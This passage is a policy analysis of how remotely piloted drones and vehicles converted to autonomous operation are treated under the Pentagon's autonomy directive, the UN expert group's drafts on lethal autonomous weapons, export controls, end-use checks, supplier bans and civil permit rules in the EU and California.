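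The classification matters because senior officials must generally approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first approval, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. Among other things, they check that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that a legal review has taken place. The directive has no fixed test for "appropriate", so the officials may accept much less human involvement for one weapon than for another.

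Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are designed to act as autonomous ones
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed platforms or staffed installations against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target equipment rather than people
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles on operations, again only against equipment
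- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some jamming, against equipment.

In urgent cases the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review.

Under these rules, the army could improve the drone's navigation and add terminal guidance without senior review, as long as an operator still selects each target. Adding target selection would require the review, unless the drone used the function only to defend itself under supervision. Senior approval is meant to come before formal development, but an update to a drone already in service may never have a stage called formal development. The program office could then discover the requirement only when the software is ready to field.

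An autonomous weapon that has already been through the process needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those that the officials approved. The list is sensible, and the comparison is with the approved version, as it should be when a weapon is updated gradually. Deciding what counts as substantial still takes judgement, and the people who judge first usually work on the weapon.

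The rule on testing has a much lower threshold. Any change after initial operational testing calls for more testing to make sure that critical safety features still work. This includes regression tests, in which engineers repeat old tests to check whether new software has broken something. So an American update can go through testing without reaching the senior officials again. For counter-drone equipment, however, the Pentagon's September 2026 memorandum limits repeat safety reviews to material changes.

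The directive also requires that if the radio link fails, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not "autonomously select and engage" targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. A drone may therefore finish an attack on a truck its pilot chose, but it may not choose another truck to attack. The fifth release in the example above would break this rule.

Under the rule, a service that wants a weapon to choose its own targets after losing contact can still declare it autonomous and put it through the senior review. The rule mainly stops services from skipping that review on the grounds that the weapon needs an operator when the link works.

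### Two clauses in the UN draft

According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), attempts to agree international rules have centred on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. A group of governmental experts has been drafting elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The group works by consensus, so any member state can block proposed wording.

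GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft of 18 December, characterised LAWS as weapons combined with technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. Of its two clauses on legal review, the general one covered the study, development, acquisition or adoption of LAWS, in words close to those of Article 36. The other covered modifications to "existing LAWS" that significantly affect how they identify, select and engage targets, or their anticipated effects.

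A piloted drone isn't a LAWS, because its operator identifies and selects the targets. Giving those tasks to software creates a LAWS rather than modifying an existing one, so only the general clause applies.

| Change | Before | After | Clause that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better navigation | Not a LAWS | Not a LAWS | Neither |
| Terminal guidance to a target the operator chose | Not a LAWS | Not a LAWS, unless the software can switch to another target | Neither, or the general clause if it can switch |
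| Software selects targets | Not a LAWS | LAWS | General clause |
| A later update to that software | LAWS | LAWS | Modifications clause, if the effect is significant |

Under the draft, a conversion would still get a review if a ministry ran it as a development project. A review would be less certain if the change came in an update. The modifications clause would have covered changes to weapons a state already owned, but only if those weapons were already autonomous. An official responsible for piloted drones could therefore conclude that it did not apply to her. She would apply the general clause only if she realised that the update amounted to developing or adopting a LAWS.

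The draft also did not cover the early steps of a gradual conversion. Of the five releases described earlier, the first three would fall under neither clause. The fourth would fall under the general clause, and only the fifth could be a modification to an existing LAWS. Replacing "existing LAWS" with "any weapon system" would have covered most of these early steps, but it would also have brought ordinary missiles into a text on autonomy.

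Under a separate measure in the draft, states were to ensure that a weapon system could not significantly modify its own mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning, without human intervention. This would prevent a drone from enlarging its own search area during a flight, but it would not restrict an engineer who enlarged it between flights.

In December, the review clauses were recommendations that states "should" follow in addition to their existing legal obligations. In *Box IV* (2026), its March statement, Stop Killer Robots asked the experts to delete the reference to those obligations because it wanted the text to become legally binding.

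### How the wording changed in September

The experts held their last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. On the fourth day the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a revised draft. He had amended the paragraph on reviews to allow for differences in national obligations, according to United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial speech-recognition transcript of that morning. Under the new version, states "must" conduct reviews in accordance with their obligations under applicable international law. The verb was stronger than the one used in December, but a state with no duty to review could argue that the sentence added nothing.

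Several states nevertheless objected to it that afternoon, according to the transcript of the next meeting, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The United States wanted to delete "must". Türkiye has not joined the protocol, so it objected to language taken from Article 36 and asked to restore "as appropriate". Panama answered that the reference to each state's own obligations already covered this concern. India was satisfied with the new opening but wanted to insert "existing" before "obligations".

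The modifications clause drew stronger objections. The US said it could not accept the clause, citing reasons it had given at earlier meetings. Russia asked to delete a sub-paragraph, though the transcript doesn't show which one. The British delegate argued that the clause was badly drafted because it called for checking whether the modification complied with the law, rather than how the modification affects the system's ability to be used lawfully.

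Her criticism is sound. A software patch neither complies with the law nor breaks it until someone uses the weapon. Brazil, which called the paragraph "absolutely central", reminded the meeting that the US had once suggested different wording, based on whether a change substantially alters the circumstances in which a weapon can lawfully be used. This would be a better test for conversions than the December draft's, if the experts applied it to all weapons. It would cover terminal guidance, because a drone that nobody can call off can lawfully be used in fewer circumstances than one with a pilot watching. Its one practical drawback is that officials would have to do some legal analysis to find out whether they need a legal review.

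The Pentagon's own directive requires new approval for autonomous weapons that have changed substantially, but the US government can change that policy whenever it likes. An international text would be much harder to revise, and other states could hold the United States to it, which may explain American opposition.

Delegations also disagreed over requirements that affect how well anyone can review an update. The revised draft called for systems to be reliable, predictable and traceable. The chair had already dropped "explainable", which several delegations regretted. The US and Israel wanted to delete the whole sub-paragraph, and Israel said it was unclear what standard "traceable" set. Pakistan replied that nobody could ensure accountability without traceability. A researcher from Nottingham University defined traceability as recording, keeping and reconstructing a system's inputs, outputs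 and behaviour, a definition that would help reviewers a good deal. Türkiye objected, fairly, that absolute predictability is unrealistic for systems that learn. Pakistan accepted this, saying it was not seeking absolute predictability and was open to a qualifier.

### The adopted report

The group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 September. The Italian Foreign Ministry (2026) described it as an agreement among the convention's 128 states parties. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

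Much of the last bargaining took place in informal meetings, and the formal debates do not show whether the modifications clause survived or how it was worded. By the final evening, the text on legal reviews had moved from paragraph 38 to 37. An official who wants to rely on the clause should take its wording from the final report, because the December and September drafts are out of date.

According to the United Nations transcript of a formal meeting shortly before the adoption, the chair said that the words "is capable of" govern the group's whole characterisation of LAWS. The group had considered but not adopted definitions based on a system's purpose or primary function. A manufacturer therefore could not exclude a drone from the characterisation by saying it designed the drone for a pilot.

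On this reading, a conversion happens when the weapon gains the capability. A company that installs target-selection software in spring and drops the approval step in autumn has a LAWS from spring. Spring is also a better date for a legal review than autumn, when the software actually takes over the task, because the review should come before the first autonomous attack. This reading also means that a drone sold as piloted, with a target-selection mode switched off, could be a LAWS from the day of purchase. A drone that would first need new software is a less certain case, because "capable" might refer only to the drone as it stands.

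The chair also explained that a weapon falls outside the characterisation when people choose a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation they have identified. If they choose only a category and the system decides which objects in it to attack, the weapon is still a LAWS. An order to attack the six trucks parked at a named crossroads would therefore keep a weapon outside the characterisation, but an order to attack trucks would not. The reported Zaporizhzhia strike would be hard to classify, since people chose the petrol station and software reportedly chose among the objects there.

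None of this has the force of a treaty. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the report creates no new obligations and that each state conducts legal reviews in its own way. It added that nothing in the report should require anyone to share source code or training data. A state that buys foreign software might need some of that material for a proper review, so it should secure access in the purchase contract.

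### Manufacture and transfer

The December draft had a paragraph under which states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law. It allowed small numbers of them for training and developing countermeasures. The chair removed the paragraph from the September draft. He explained that some delegations could not accept "shall", which they considered treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. He left open the possibility of returning to the subject in later negotiations.

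Austria, Brazil, Germany, Ireland and New Zealand were among those that regretted the deletion, but none of them blocked the report over it. Germany said for the record that it still considered manufacture and transfer integral to future negotiations. Armenia, which considers the responsible transfer of military technology with autonomous capabilities important, regretted that the revised text did not address the risks of transfer and diversion.

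Two proposals that afternoon would have restored part of the subject. India suggested that states prevent the diversion, theft or illicit acquisition of LAWS. Russia suggested adding language from the group's 2019 report, which mentions the risks of proliferation and of acquisition by terrorist groups. Russia also wanted to delete a paragraph on design and development. South Korea thought Russia's proposed text could replace that paragraph, but Brazil, Mexico and others insisted on keeping it.

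Losing the manufacture and transfer paragraph matters less for conversions than these reactions suggest. The paragraph applied only to LAWS that could not be used lawfully, and a piloted drone isn't a LAWS when it is sold. A seller could have shipped piloted drones and sent the target-selection software a year later. Sending the software would have raised an awkward question about whether software alone is a weapon system. Armenia's concern about technologies that incorporate autonomous capabilities is closer to this problem, which is otherwise left to export controls.

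### What the November conference decided

The experts recommended that the convention's Seventh Review Conference endorse their elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records positions that were already far apart at the preparatory meeting in September. Austria said that another mandate for discussion would solve nothing and called for negotiations on a protocol. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions, argued that LAWS could reduce harm in war, and wanted states to decide for themselves how to exercise human control. China asked for a mandate that everyone could accept.

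Supporters of a treaty could point to growing support among states. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) counts 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members. In a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states backed a resolution that called for negotiating an instrument. Neither level of support is enough in a forum that requires consensus. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

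The conference met in Geneva from 16 November until early on 21 November. It gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol (News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). The Swiss ambassador who presided told reporters that some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

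The United States and Russia both opposed a binding agreement, but they seem to have acted differently in the talks. LB.ua, citing the Guardian, reports that Russia obstructed stronger limits by drawing out the proceedings, while it says only that the US did not support binding rules. It lists Ukraine among the countries that supported or were willing to accept a protocol, although Ukraine has reportedly tested autonomous weapons of its own.

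The ICRC regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". It again called for a ban on unpredictable and anti-personnel autonomous weapons and binding restrictions on the rest. In a working paper for the August session, the ICRC (2026) proposed limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. These would include tanks but not petrol stations, which become military objectives only through their use, location or purpose. This limit would restrict many conversions more tightly than a rule on reviews, because it would apply whether or not anyone had noticed that the weapon had changed.

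The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. Her optimism has some basis, because the experts now have a text that every party accepted and an instruction to turn it into an instrument. But the mandate creates no new duties. Until at least 2028, whether a converted weapon gets a new review will depend on Article 36 for states that have joined the protocol, and on national policy for the US and others that have not.

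The experts could use the two years to cover conversions explicitly, by requiring a review of any change that lets a weapon select its own targets. Such a requirement is easy to draft but will be harder to agree on, since in September the United States would not accept a review clause for changes to weapons that were already autonomous.

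## Checking a sale or export for later autonomous use

With no treaty rule on transfers, the last outsider to examine a convertible drone may be an export official. Suppose a US company wants to sell 200 piloted drones to a pipeline operator abroad. Each drone has a camera, a spare port for an add-on computer and a way to receive updates over the internet. It can fly for two hours, cover 80 km and carry 3 kg. (The sale is invented.)

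The official has to decide whether the company needs a licence for the sale, for a later update, or for sending a trained model or technical data abroad. The answer usually depends on how far and how long the drone can fly, what it can carry, who will use it and for what purpose, and rarely on whether a person flies it.

### What brings a drone under control

Governments agree on lists of sensitive items in voluntary groups and then write the lists into their own laws. One such group, the 35-state Missile Technology Control Regime, tries to limit the spread of systems that could deliver weapons of mass destruction. Its *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) places drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km in the most sensitive category. A less sensitive category covers other drones with a range of at least 300 km, whatever they carry.

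The annex defines range without regard to the limits of the data link. If a piloted drone has fuel for 400 km but its radio reaches only 50 km, its range under the annex is 400 km. This stops a seller from passing off a long-range drone as a short-range one by fitting a weak radio. It also means that converting the drone to autonomous operation doesn't change its category, even though conversion might let it fly the full 400 km.

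Autonomy does appear in the annex's entry for drones that can spray more than 20 litres. The entry covers those that have autonomous flight control and navigation, or that a human operator can fly beyond direct vision range. Adding autonomy to a crop sprayer could therefore make it a listed item, unless it was already listed because its pilot could fly it out of sight.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states, deals with conventional arms and dual-use goods. Its current *Control Lists* include changes agreed in December 2025, and each member decides when to apply them. In January 2026, the US version of the entry on civil drones, 9A012, covered drones designed to fly out of the operator's sight that could stay up for at least an hour, or for at least 30 minutes if they could also take off and fly steadily in gusts of 25 knots (Federal Register, 2026). The "operator" could be someone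 who only initiates the flight, so a drone that flies itself after launch still has an operator.

Autonomy used to matter more in EU export controls. Catrain, Torres and colleagues (2016), in *Extended Export Control Rules for UAVs in the EU Enacted*, explain that until December 2015 the EU's control list covered any drone with autonomous flight control and navigation, such as an autopilot, and any that could be controlled beyond direct vision range. The EU then adopted the endurance limits agreed in the international regimes. Restoring the old test would not help much with conversions, because a piloted drone that could fly out of sight was already on the list.

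The United States keeps weapons and other military items on a separate Munitions List. In January 2025 the State Department revised a note on ground vehicles, explaining that the type of control is irrelevant to whether a vehicle belongs on the list (Federal Register, 2025). A remotely driven armoured vehicle and an autonomous one are therefore classified alike. Autonomy can still matter elsewhere on the list, which has had an entry for flight-control systems that let drones swarm.

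The Arms Trade Treaty, which had 115 parties in 2024, covers types of conventional weapon, such as combat aircraft and missiles, and requires a party to assess whether an export could be used for serious violations of international humanitarian law. Grand-Clément calls it a notable exception among mechanisms that barely connect a drone's export to its use. An official assessing the export of an armed piloted drone could reasonably consider whether the buyer is likely to convert it to autonomous operation. The treaty also encourages parties to reassess an authorisation when they learn something new. But it doesn't cover an unarmed pipeline drone, which isn't a conventional weapon, and the United States has signed the treaty without ratifying it.

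| Rules | What brings a drone under control | Role of autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Range, payload or spraying capacity | An alternative to remote piloting in the entry on sprayers |
| Wassenaar's civil drone entry, as applied by the US in January 2026 | Design for flight out of sight, plus endurance | None |
| US Munitions List | Military design or features | Irrelevant for ground vehicles, relevant for some swarming systems |
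| EU list, as amended in December 2015 | Endurance, range or spraying capacity | As in the missile regime |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Type of weapon, then the risk of unlawful use | Not mentioned |

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The date of the sale affects which controls apply. In July 2026 the two-hour drone was subject to the stricter of two US national-security controls, and the company would generally have needed a licence or a specific exemption to send it anywhere except Australia, Britain and Canada. In mid-August the Commerce Department raised the threshold for these controls to three hours, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Further Eases Export Controls for Drones* (2026). The department also dropped the gust test and removed national-security controls on related software and technology for drones below the threshold. The controls on military end uses and end users remain.

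An earlier rule, in force from 20 January, had let companies send drones with less than an hour's endurance to most Wassenaar members without a licence. The department expected it to save only 30 licence applications a year. It reasoned that foreign manufacturers already sell comparable drones. This is persuasive for the aircraft, since refusing a sale achieves little if the buyer can order something similar elsewhere. The argument is weaker for software, because a buyer may have many airframes to choose from but few programs that can reliably take over from a pilot.

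The US has also relaxed its export policy on large drones. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime apply a "strong presumption to deny" exports in its most sensitive category, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*. On 15 September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review advanced military drones much as it reviews crewed fighter aircraft, the National Law Review reports. The Commerce Department's licensing policy already exempted large drones slower than 800 km/h from automatic refusal, according to a January 2025 copy from the Bureau of Industry and Security. The US has been proposing looser guidelines to its partners since 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). Supporters argue that foreign competitors are taking sales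 from American firms, and opponents want to keep standards that are widely regarded as effective, but neither argument depends on whether a person or software flies the drone.

A revised EU control list took effect on 15 November 2025. The European Commission's *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) shows that the list follows the missile regime's March 2024 annex, among others. A French company selling the same two-hour drone would probably still need authorisation, because the EU's 2015 entry sets the limit at one hour.

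According to the European Studies Unit's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*, the revised EU list also contains items that the international regimes had not agreed on, including quantum computers and equipment for making semiconductors. SIPRI attributes the growing use of such separate controls to a Russian veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which decides by consensus. The EU could add conversion software in the same way without Russia's consent, but this would not affect sellers in countries that did not adopt the same control.

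### A control on conversion, but from crewed to uncrewed

Entry 9A012 also covers equipment "specially designed" to convert a crewed aircraft into a listed drone. The missile regime's annex has a matching provision for software that integrates this equipment with the aircraft and software that operates the aircraft without a crew. Neither the US entry nor the annex's entries on complete drones has a similar provision for converting a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one.

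Given what the rules were written to prevent, it makes sense that they omit the conversion of remotely piloted drones to autonomous operation. Removing the pilot from an old aircraft may produce something close to a cruise missile, whereas a remotely piloted drone could already carry the same payload over the same distance before its conversion. The omission is harder to defend if the concern is who chooses the target.

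A counterpart control that copied the existing wording would still miss many items. In the missile regime, something is "specially designed" for a purpose only if it has no other function or use. US law defines the term differently and in more detail. A small computer that can run a drone, a factory camera or a delivery robot would not meet the missile regime's definition, nor would software that follows pipelines as readily as roads. Controlling every program that can navigate by itself would be too broad, since it would cover a crop sprayer's route planner and the lost-link behaviour of many ordinary drones.

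A better entry would cover software that selects objects to use force against. Because munitions lists already cover much of the software that companies design for weapons, the new entry would mainly clarify cases in which a company modifies civil detection software for a weapon. It would be worth having, but it would not help with civil software that a buyer modifies after delivery.

### The sale, the update and the model

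On the day of the sale, the official finds that the 80 km drone's range is too short for the missile regime to cover it, and its endurance is below the new US national-security threshold. The company can probably ship it without a licence unless the destination or buyer is restricted. The spare port and update channel make the drone easy to convert, but they don't affect this result.

An exporter may still need permission for an unlisted item because of what the buyer will do with it. Article 4 of the EU regulation covers uses connected with weapons of mass destruction, military uses in countries under an arms embargo, and parts for military goods that left the EU without authorisation. Some countries go further, such as Latvia, which requires authorisation as soon as an exporter has grounds for suspecting one of these uses (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). A rule based on suspicion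 suits convertible drones fairly well, because a buyer who insists on the spare port but has no interest in the inspection software gives the seller grounds for suspicion. But the rule applies only to the uses listed in Article 4, which do not include autonomous flight.

A year later, the company sends an update that lets the drones follow the pipeline by themselves. Under US and EU law, sending controlled software abroad over the internet is an export, just like shipping it on a disc. But this software is almost certainly uncontrolled because it is made for an uncontrolled drone, so the official may never hear about the update.

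Different rules would apply if the drone could fly 400 km. The missile regime's annex lists software that coordinates more than one subsystem and is specially designed or modified for drones of that range. A program that connects the camera to the flight controls would probably qualify. Approval to export a drone also covers later bug fixes, but only if they do not otherwise enhance its capability or performance. An update that takes over the pilot's work clearly enhances the drone's capability, so the company would need separate authorisation if the software is listed. A rule on conversion should look much like this, but this one applies to large drones, which already get the most scrutiny, and many of the drones converted in Ukraine are small.

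US law may also cover a later change in how the drones are used. The Commerce Department regulates transfers within a foreign country as well as exports, and a change of end use counts as a transfer even if the item stays where it is. If the pipeline operator began using the drones to attack people, that could be a transfer that needs permission. Switching to autonomous inspection of the same pipeline probably would not be, because the end use would be the same.

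Models and data are harder to classify. The missile regime defines software as a collection of programs, and technology as specific information required to develop, produce or use a product. A trained model is mostly a large table of numbers that a program reads, so it could fall under either definition. The annex gives "models" and "algorithms" as examples of technical data, but alongside blueprints and formulae, which suggests that its drafters meant engineering models. Recordings of pilots at work are even less likely to be covered, unless someone can show that they are required to build a listed system. These distinctions don't affect the 80 km drone, because the drone itself is not listed.

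The official could therefore ask the exporter to classify the model by what it does and the drone it is meant for, and to get a written ruling before anyone sends the model. Ukraine avoids the problem for models developed in its battlefield-data project by treating them as military goods, whatever product they end up in. This rule is simple to apply, but it requires officials to know where a model was trained, which is not obvious from the file.

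A buyer can also convert the drones without importing anything else. If a local university or the pipeline operator's own engineers write the software, US officials can rely only on the terms of the original sale.

### Why an inspector can count every drone and miss the change

Those terms often include an end-use certificate, in which the buyer or its government names the final user and purpose and usually promises not to pass the goods on without permission. Some exporting governments also send an inspector to the site after delivery to compare serial numbers with the shipping papers and look for signs that the goods have gone to someone else.

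End-use checks were designed to find diversion and can do that well, but they can miss conversion to autonomous operation. If a pipeline operator has given 30 of its 200 drones to a militia, an inspector will find only 170. If it has instead converted all 200, she will find every drone in the right hangar with the right serial number. The operator's end-use certificate, which says it will use the drones to inspect pipelines, could also still be true.

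An official concerned about conversion should include terms about it in the certificate. The buyer could promise to have a person command each flight, to report any software or add-on computer that takes over a named function, and to let inspectors examine the software at the control station as well as on the aircraft.

Inspectors do not need to examine every aircraft. If the operator has installed an update on the whole fleet, examining one drone is enough to reveal it. If it has converted only 10 of the 200, an inspector who examines 20 at random has about a 66% chance of including at least one of them. This assumes that she can recognise the change, that all 200 drones are present, and that nobody restored the old software before she arrived. Making the visit unannounced is more useful than enlarging the sample because it gives the operator less opportunity to restore that software.

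She also needs to know what the approved version looked like, so the seller should give the licensing authority a reference copy before delivery. This is a modest request, but it has to be made as a condition of a licence, and since August 2026 the sale of this drone may not need one.

### Computers and software that anyone can buy

Purchases of items that don't look like weapons are the hardest to control. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* notes that the computers in the Zaporizhzhia drones were general-purpose modules, which are useful in any low-power machine that has to interpret camera images.

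Officials could try to control such a computer by its performance, but then every delivery robot and factory camera that needs the same performance would also need a licence. Rules based on destination are more practical, and both the US and the EU restrict exports of many ordinary electronic goods to Russia, but smugglers get around these restrictions. Rupprecht Law's *Drone Export Control Laws* quotes from a US prosecution over a scheme that sent millions of dollars' worth of dual-use electronics to Russia, including drone and missile components later found on the battlefield in Ukraine. Such a prosecution can punish the intermediaries but cannot recover parts already shipped.

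For the pipeline drone, it is more useful for the official to ask about the port than about the computer, because the seller decides what the port allows and nobody can control which computer the buyer orders later. A port that only powers a gas sensor is unremarkable. If it also lets a third-party device command the flight, it gives the buyer a ready-made route to conversion.

Open software is even harder to check, because there may be no seller. The missile regime's controls do not apply to technology "in the public domain", meaning technology made available without restrictions on its further dissemination. They also exempt general-purpose, mass-market software. A developer can therefore publish navigation code, and a foreign army can use it without anything that legally counts as an export.

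### The argument over open robotics

In *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, Righetti and Boulanin (2026) argue that robotics researchers have given this problem too little attention. Righetti is a roboticist at New York University, and Boulanin directs a research programme at SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. They point out that only a few states and other well-resourced groups can build a nuclear weapon, but a motivated individual can build a mobile weapon from open designs and shop-bought parts. Yet robotics has almost none of the rules and screening for dangerous publications that nuclear and biological research have.

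Ukrainian manufacturers use Betaflight, an open flight-control program, in their attack drones. ROS, a software ecosystem for civilian robots, now has a military version. The Islamic State has used open software with commercial drones for almost a decade. These cases show that open software makes weapons easier to build, but not how much harder building them would have been without it. Ukraine, at least, had the engineers and the motive to write its own flight controller.

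Righetti and Boulanin also defend openness because it spreads knowledge beyond rich institutions, lets other researchers reproduce results and speeds up work across the field. They say that closing research indiscriminately would be "a very damaging response", and that military use is not necessarily misuse. Openness can also help with safety, since outsiders can inspect published code for faults and an auditor can compare it with the code running on a drone.

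They propose four practices. Universities would teach dual-use risk in ordinary robotics courses, rather than in a separate ethics class that students may see as unrelated to engineering. Funders, journals and conferences would reward researchers for assessing how others could misuse their work. The research community would limit access to the riskiest material, for example by screening papers before publication or asking people who download certain code to identify themselves and state their purpose. Researchers would also agree on red lines, which they could include in the terms of use for their work.

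Righetti and Boulanin distinguish between a theoretical paper, which takes a lot of work to misuse, and a mature, well-documented package, which may take very little. They add that models able to run on many different robots are becoming easier to misuse because they need less engineering. The same distinction could be quite useful to an official deciding which software to worry about when assessing the risk of conversion. Righetti and Boulanin's example risk matrix, which multiplies likelihood by severity, each scored from one to three, is less help in borderline cases because a score of six falls in both its medium and high bands.

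Moderated access would have the most direct effect, but it could conflict with export law. The missile regime exempts listed technology that a laboratory puts on a public website. If the laboratory instead vets its users and forbids them to pass the material on, the technology is no longer in the public domain as the annex defines it, and sending it abroad may require a licence. The laboratory could therefore face a heavier legal burden for being more careful. Governments could fix this with a simple licence for vetted research access, and should do so before asking researchers to restrict anything.

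The proposals also come too late for software that is already public, such as Betaflight, because no new rule will recall the many existing copies. Screening makes most sense for tools that are not yet finished, such as a general model that could pilot unfamiliar drones with little adaptation.

### The robot makers' pledge

Some companies have set their own limits. In October 2022 Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree published an open letter against weaponising general-purpose robots. They promised not to arm their own robots or help others to do so, and to review customers' plans where possible. They also called for regulation.

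Boston Dynamics still forbids customers to weaponise its robots, and Righetti and Boulanin cite this as a working example of restrictive terms. The pledge has had less visible effect elsewhere. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed a robot dog with a rifle on its back at a military exercise in Cambodia, and observers said it looked like one of Unitree's. Even if it was, Unitree may not have broken its promise, because a buyer can attach a gun to a robot sold for another purpose. Foundation, which tested its humanoid robots in Ukraine, was not among the pledge's six signatories.

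Righetti and Boulanin call such efforts "very narrow in scope", and the pledge is particularly narrow on conversion. It concerns weapons and does not cover autonomy, so a signatory could sell an unarmed robot that patrols a border and follows people without an operator. A remotely piloted armed robot from a company that never signed could also become autonomous without anyone breaking the pledge.

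### Can a supplier forbid autonomous use?

A supplier can ban autonomous use in its contract, but the ban is hard to enforce. The company that sold the pipeline drones can stop sending updates, cancel access to its servers, refuse spare parts or sue, but only if it finds out about the breach. A buyer who wants to hide a conversion can disconnect the drones from the internet, which also makes it less effective for the supplier to cut off updates and server access, its easiest penalties.

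The manufacturer of the add-on computer is worse placed, because it usually sells through distributors and has no contract with the final user. Developers of open software can attach conditions to a licence, and Righetti and Boulanin suggest that these could justify withholding updates from offenders, blacklisting them or suing them. They see an advantage in terms that apply worldwide rather than in one jurisdiction, but concede that such terms may not be legally strong enough to hold offenders to account. A company that sues a foreign army in the courts of that army's own country is unlikely to succeed.

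Bans work best when the software runs on the supplier's servers, because the supplier can then see roughly how the buyer uses it and switch it off. Drones built to work under jamming can't rely on a server, so suppliers are least able to stop the conversions that matter most in war.

A powerful customer may refuse to accept a ban on autonomous use. In February 2026 Anthropic, a US AI company, refused to drop contract terms that barred the Pentagon from using its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted permission to use the models for any lawful purpose, and responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's refusal shows that a supplier can hold to a restriction despite serious consequences for itself, but the restriction may not prevent the use, because a defence ministry can turn to a competitor with looser terms or build its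 own system.

The dispute also raised a reasonable objection to supplier bans, that an elected government rather than a company should decide how its armed forces fight. This objection is stronger when the supplier wants a say over military policy in general than when it declines to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. A company that knows its software confuses tractors with trucks has good reason to refuse to let it choose targets, even when the customer is an elected government.

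Export officials have powers that suppliers lack. If a sale needs a licence, they can make the supplier's ban a condition of it, which makes the exporter answerable to its own government for keeping to the terms. They can also refuse the next shipment to a buyer who broke the terms. For a buyer of 200 drones, losing access to every manufacturer in the country would usually matter more than a lawsuit from a small one.

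## Civil permits for moving from remote to autonomous operation

Export officials have little control over a drone after delivery, but civil safety regulators have more because owners often need permission to fly or drive a machine in public. Regulators can require a new application before software takes over from the operator, and can withdraw permission later. EU drone law and California's rules for automated vehicles both work roughly this way. The EU's AI Act has no general permit, but someone who converts a system can become legally responsible for it as if they had made it.

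### EU drone rules: can the pilot still intervene?

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019), as amended to May 2025, defines autonomous operation as one in which a drone operates "without the remote pilot being able to intervene". This is much narrower than the usual meaning. A drone that flies a whole inspection by itself is not operating autonomously if a pilot is watching and can stop it. Britain uses the same definition, and guidance from its aviation regulator, the CAA's *GM1 Article 2(17) Definitions*, calls such a flight automatic. An automatic return to base after a lost link doesn't count as autonomous operation either.

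The regulation has three categories of operation. Operators need no prior permission in the "open" category. In the "specific" category they generally need an authorisation from the national authority, and in the "certified" category both the drone and its operator need certificates.

The open category requires a remote pilot to keep the drone at a safe distance from people, which is impossible if the pilot can't intervene. Autonomous flights therefore belong at least in the specific category, though the articles don't assign them to a category by name. They need certification if the authority finds that the risk can't be reduced enough without it, and flights over crowds can need it too.

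The operator must apply for authorisation and submit a risk assessment that covers the drone, the crew, the area, and the dangers to people on the ground and to other aircraft. The target is a level of safety equivalent to crewed aviation. The authority can later limit, suspend or revoke the authorisation, and the operator must report safety incidents.

A piloted drone that flies out of its pilot's sight is usually in the specific category already, so removing the pilot may not change its category. However, the existing authorisation may no longer fit. If the risk assessment counted the pilot's skill as a protection, the operator has to recognise that a new assessment is needed. Some experienced operators hold a certificate that lets them start new operations without an authorisation, so they may judge their own conversions.

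### A delivery van in California

Suppose a company runs 20 small electric delivery vans with a top speed of 25 miles an hour. Each van has a remote driver and nobody on board. Under the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the vans don't count as autonomous while people do all the driving.

The company becomes a "manufacturer" when it installs a system that can do all the driving, or that it designed to do so, even if it bought the vans from someone else. This is a good trigger for conversions because it covers add-on equipment and doesn't depend on how well the software works.

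| Stage | Who can take over | What the company needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Remote driving | A remote driver | Nothing under these rules |
| Testing with a driver | A test driver in the van | Tests in controlled conditions, a safety case, trained drivers and $5 million in insurance or equivalent |
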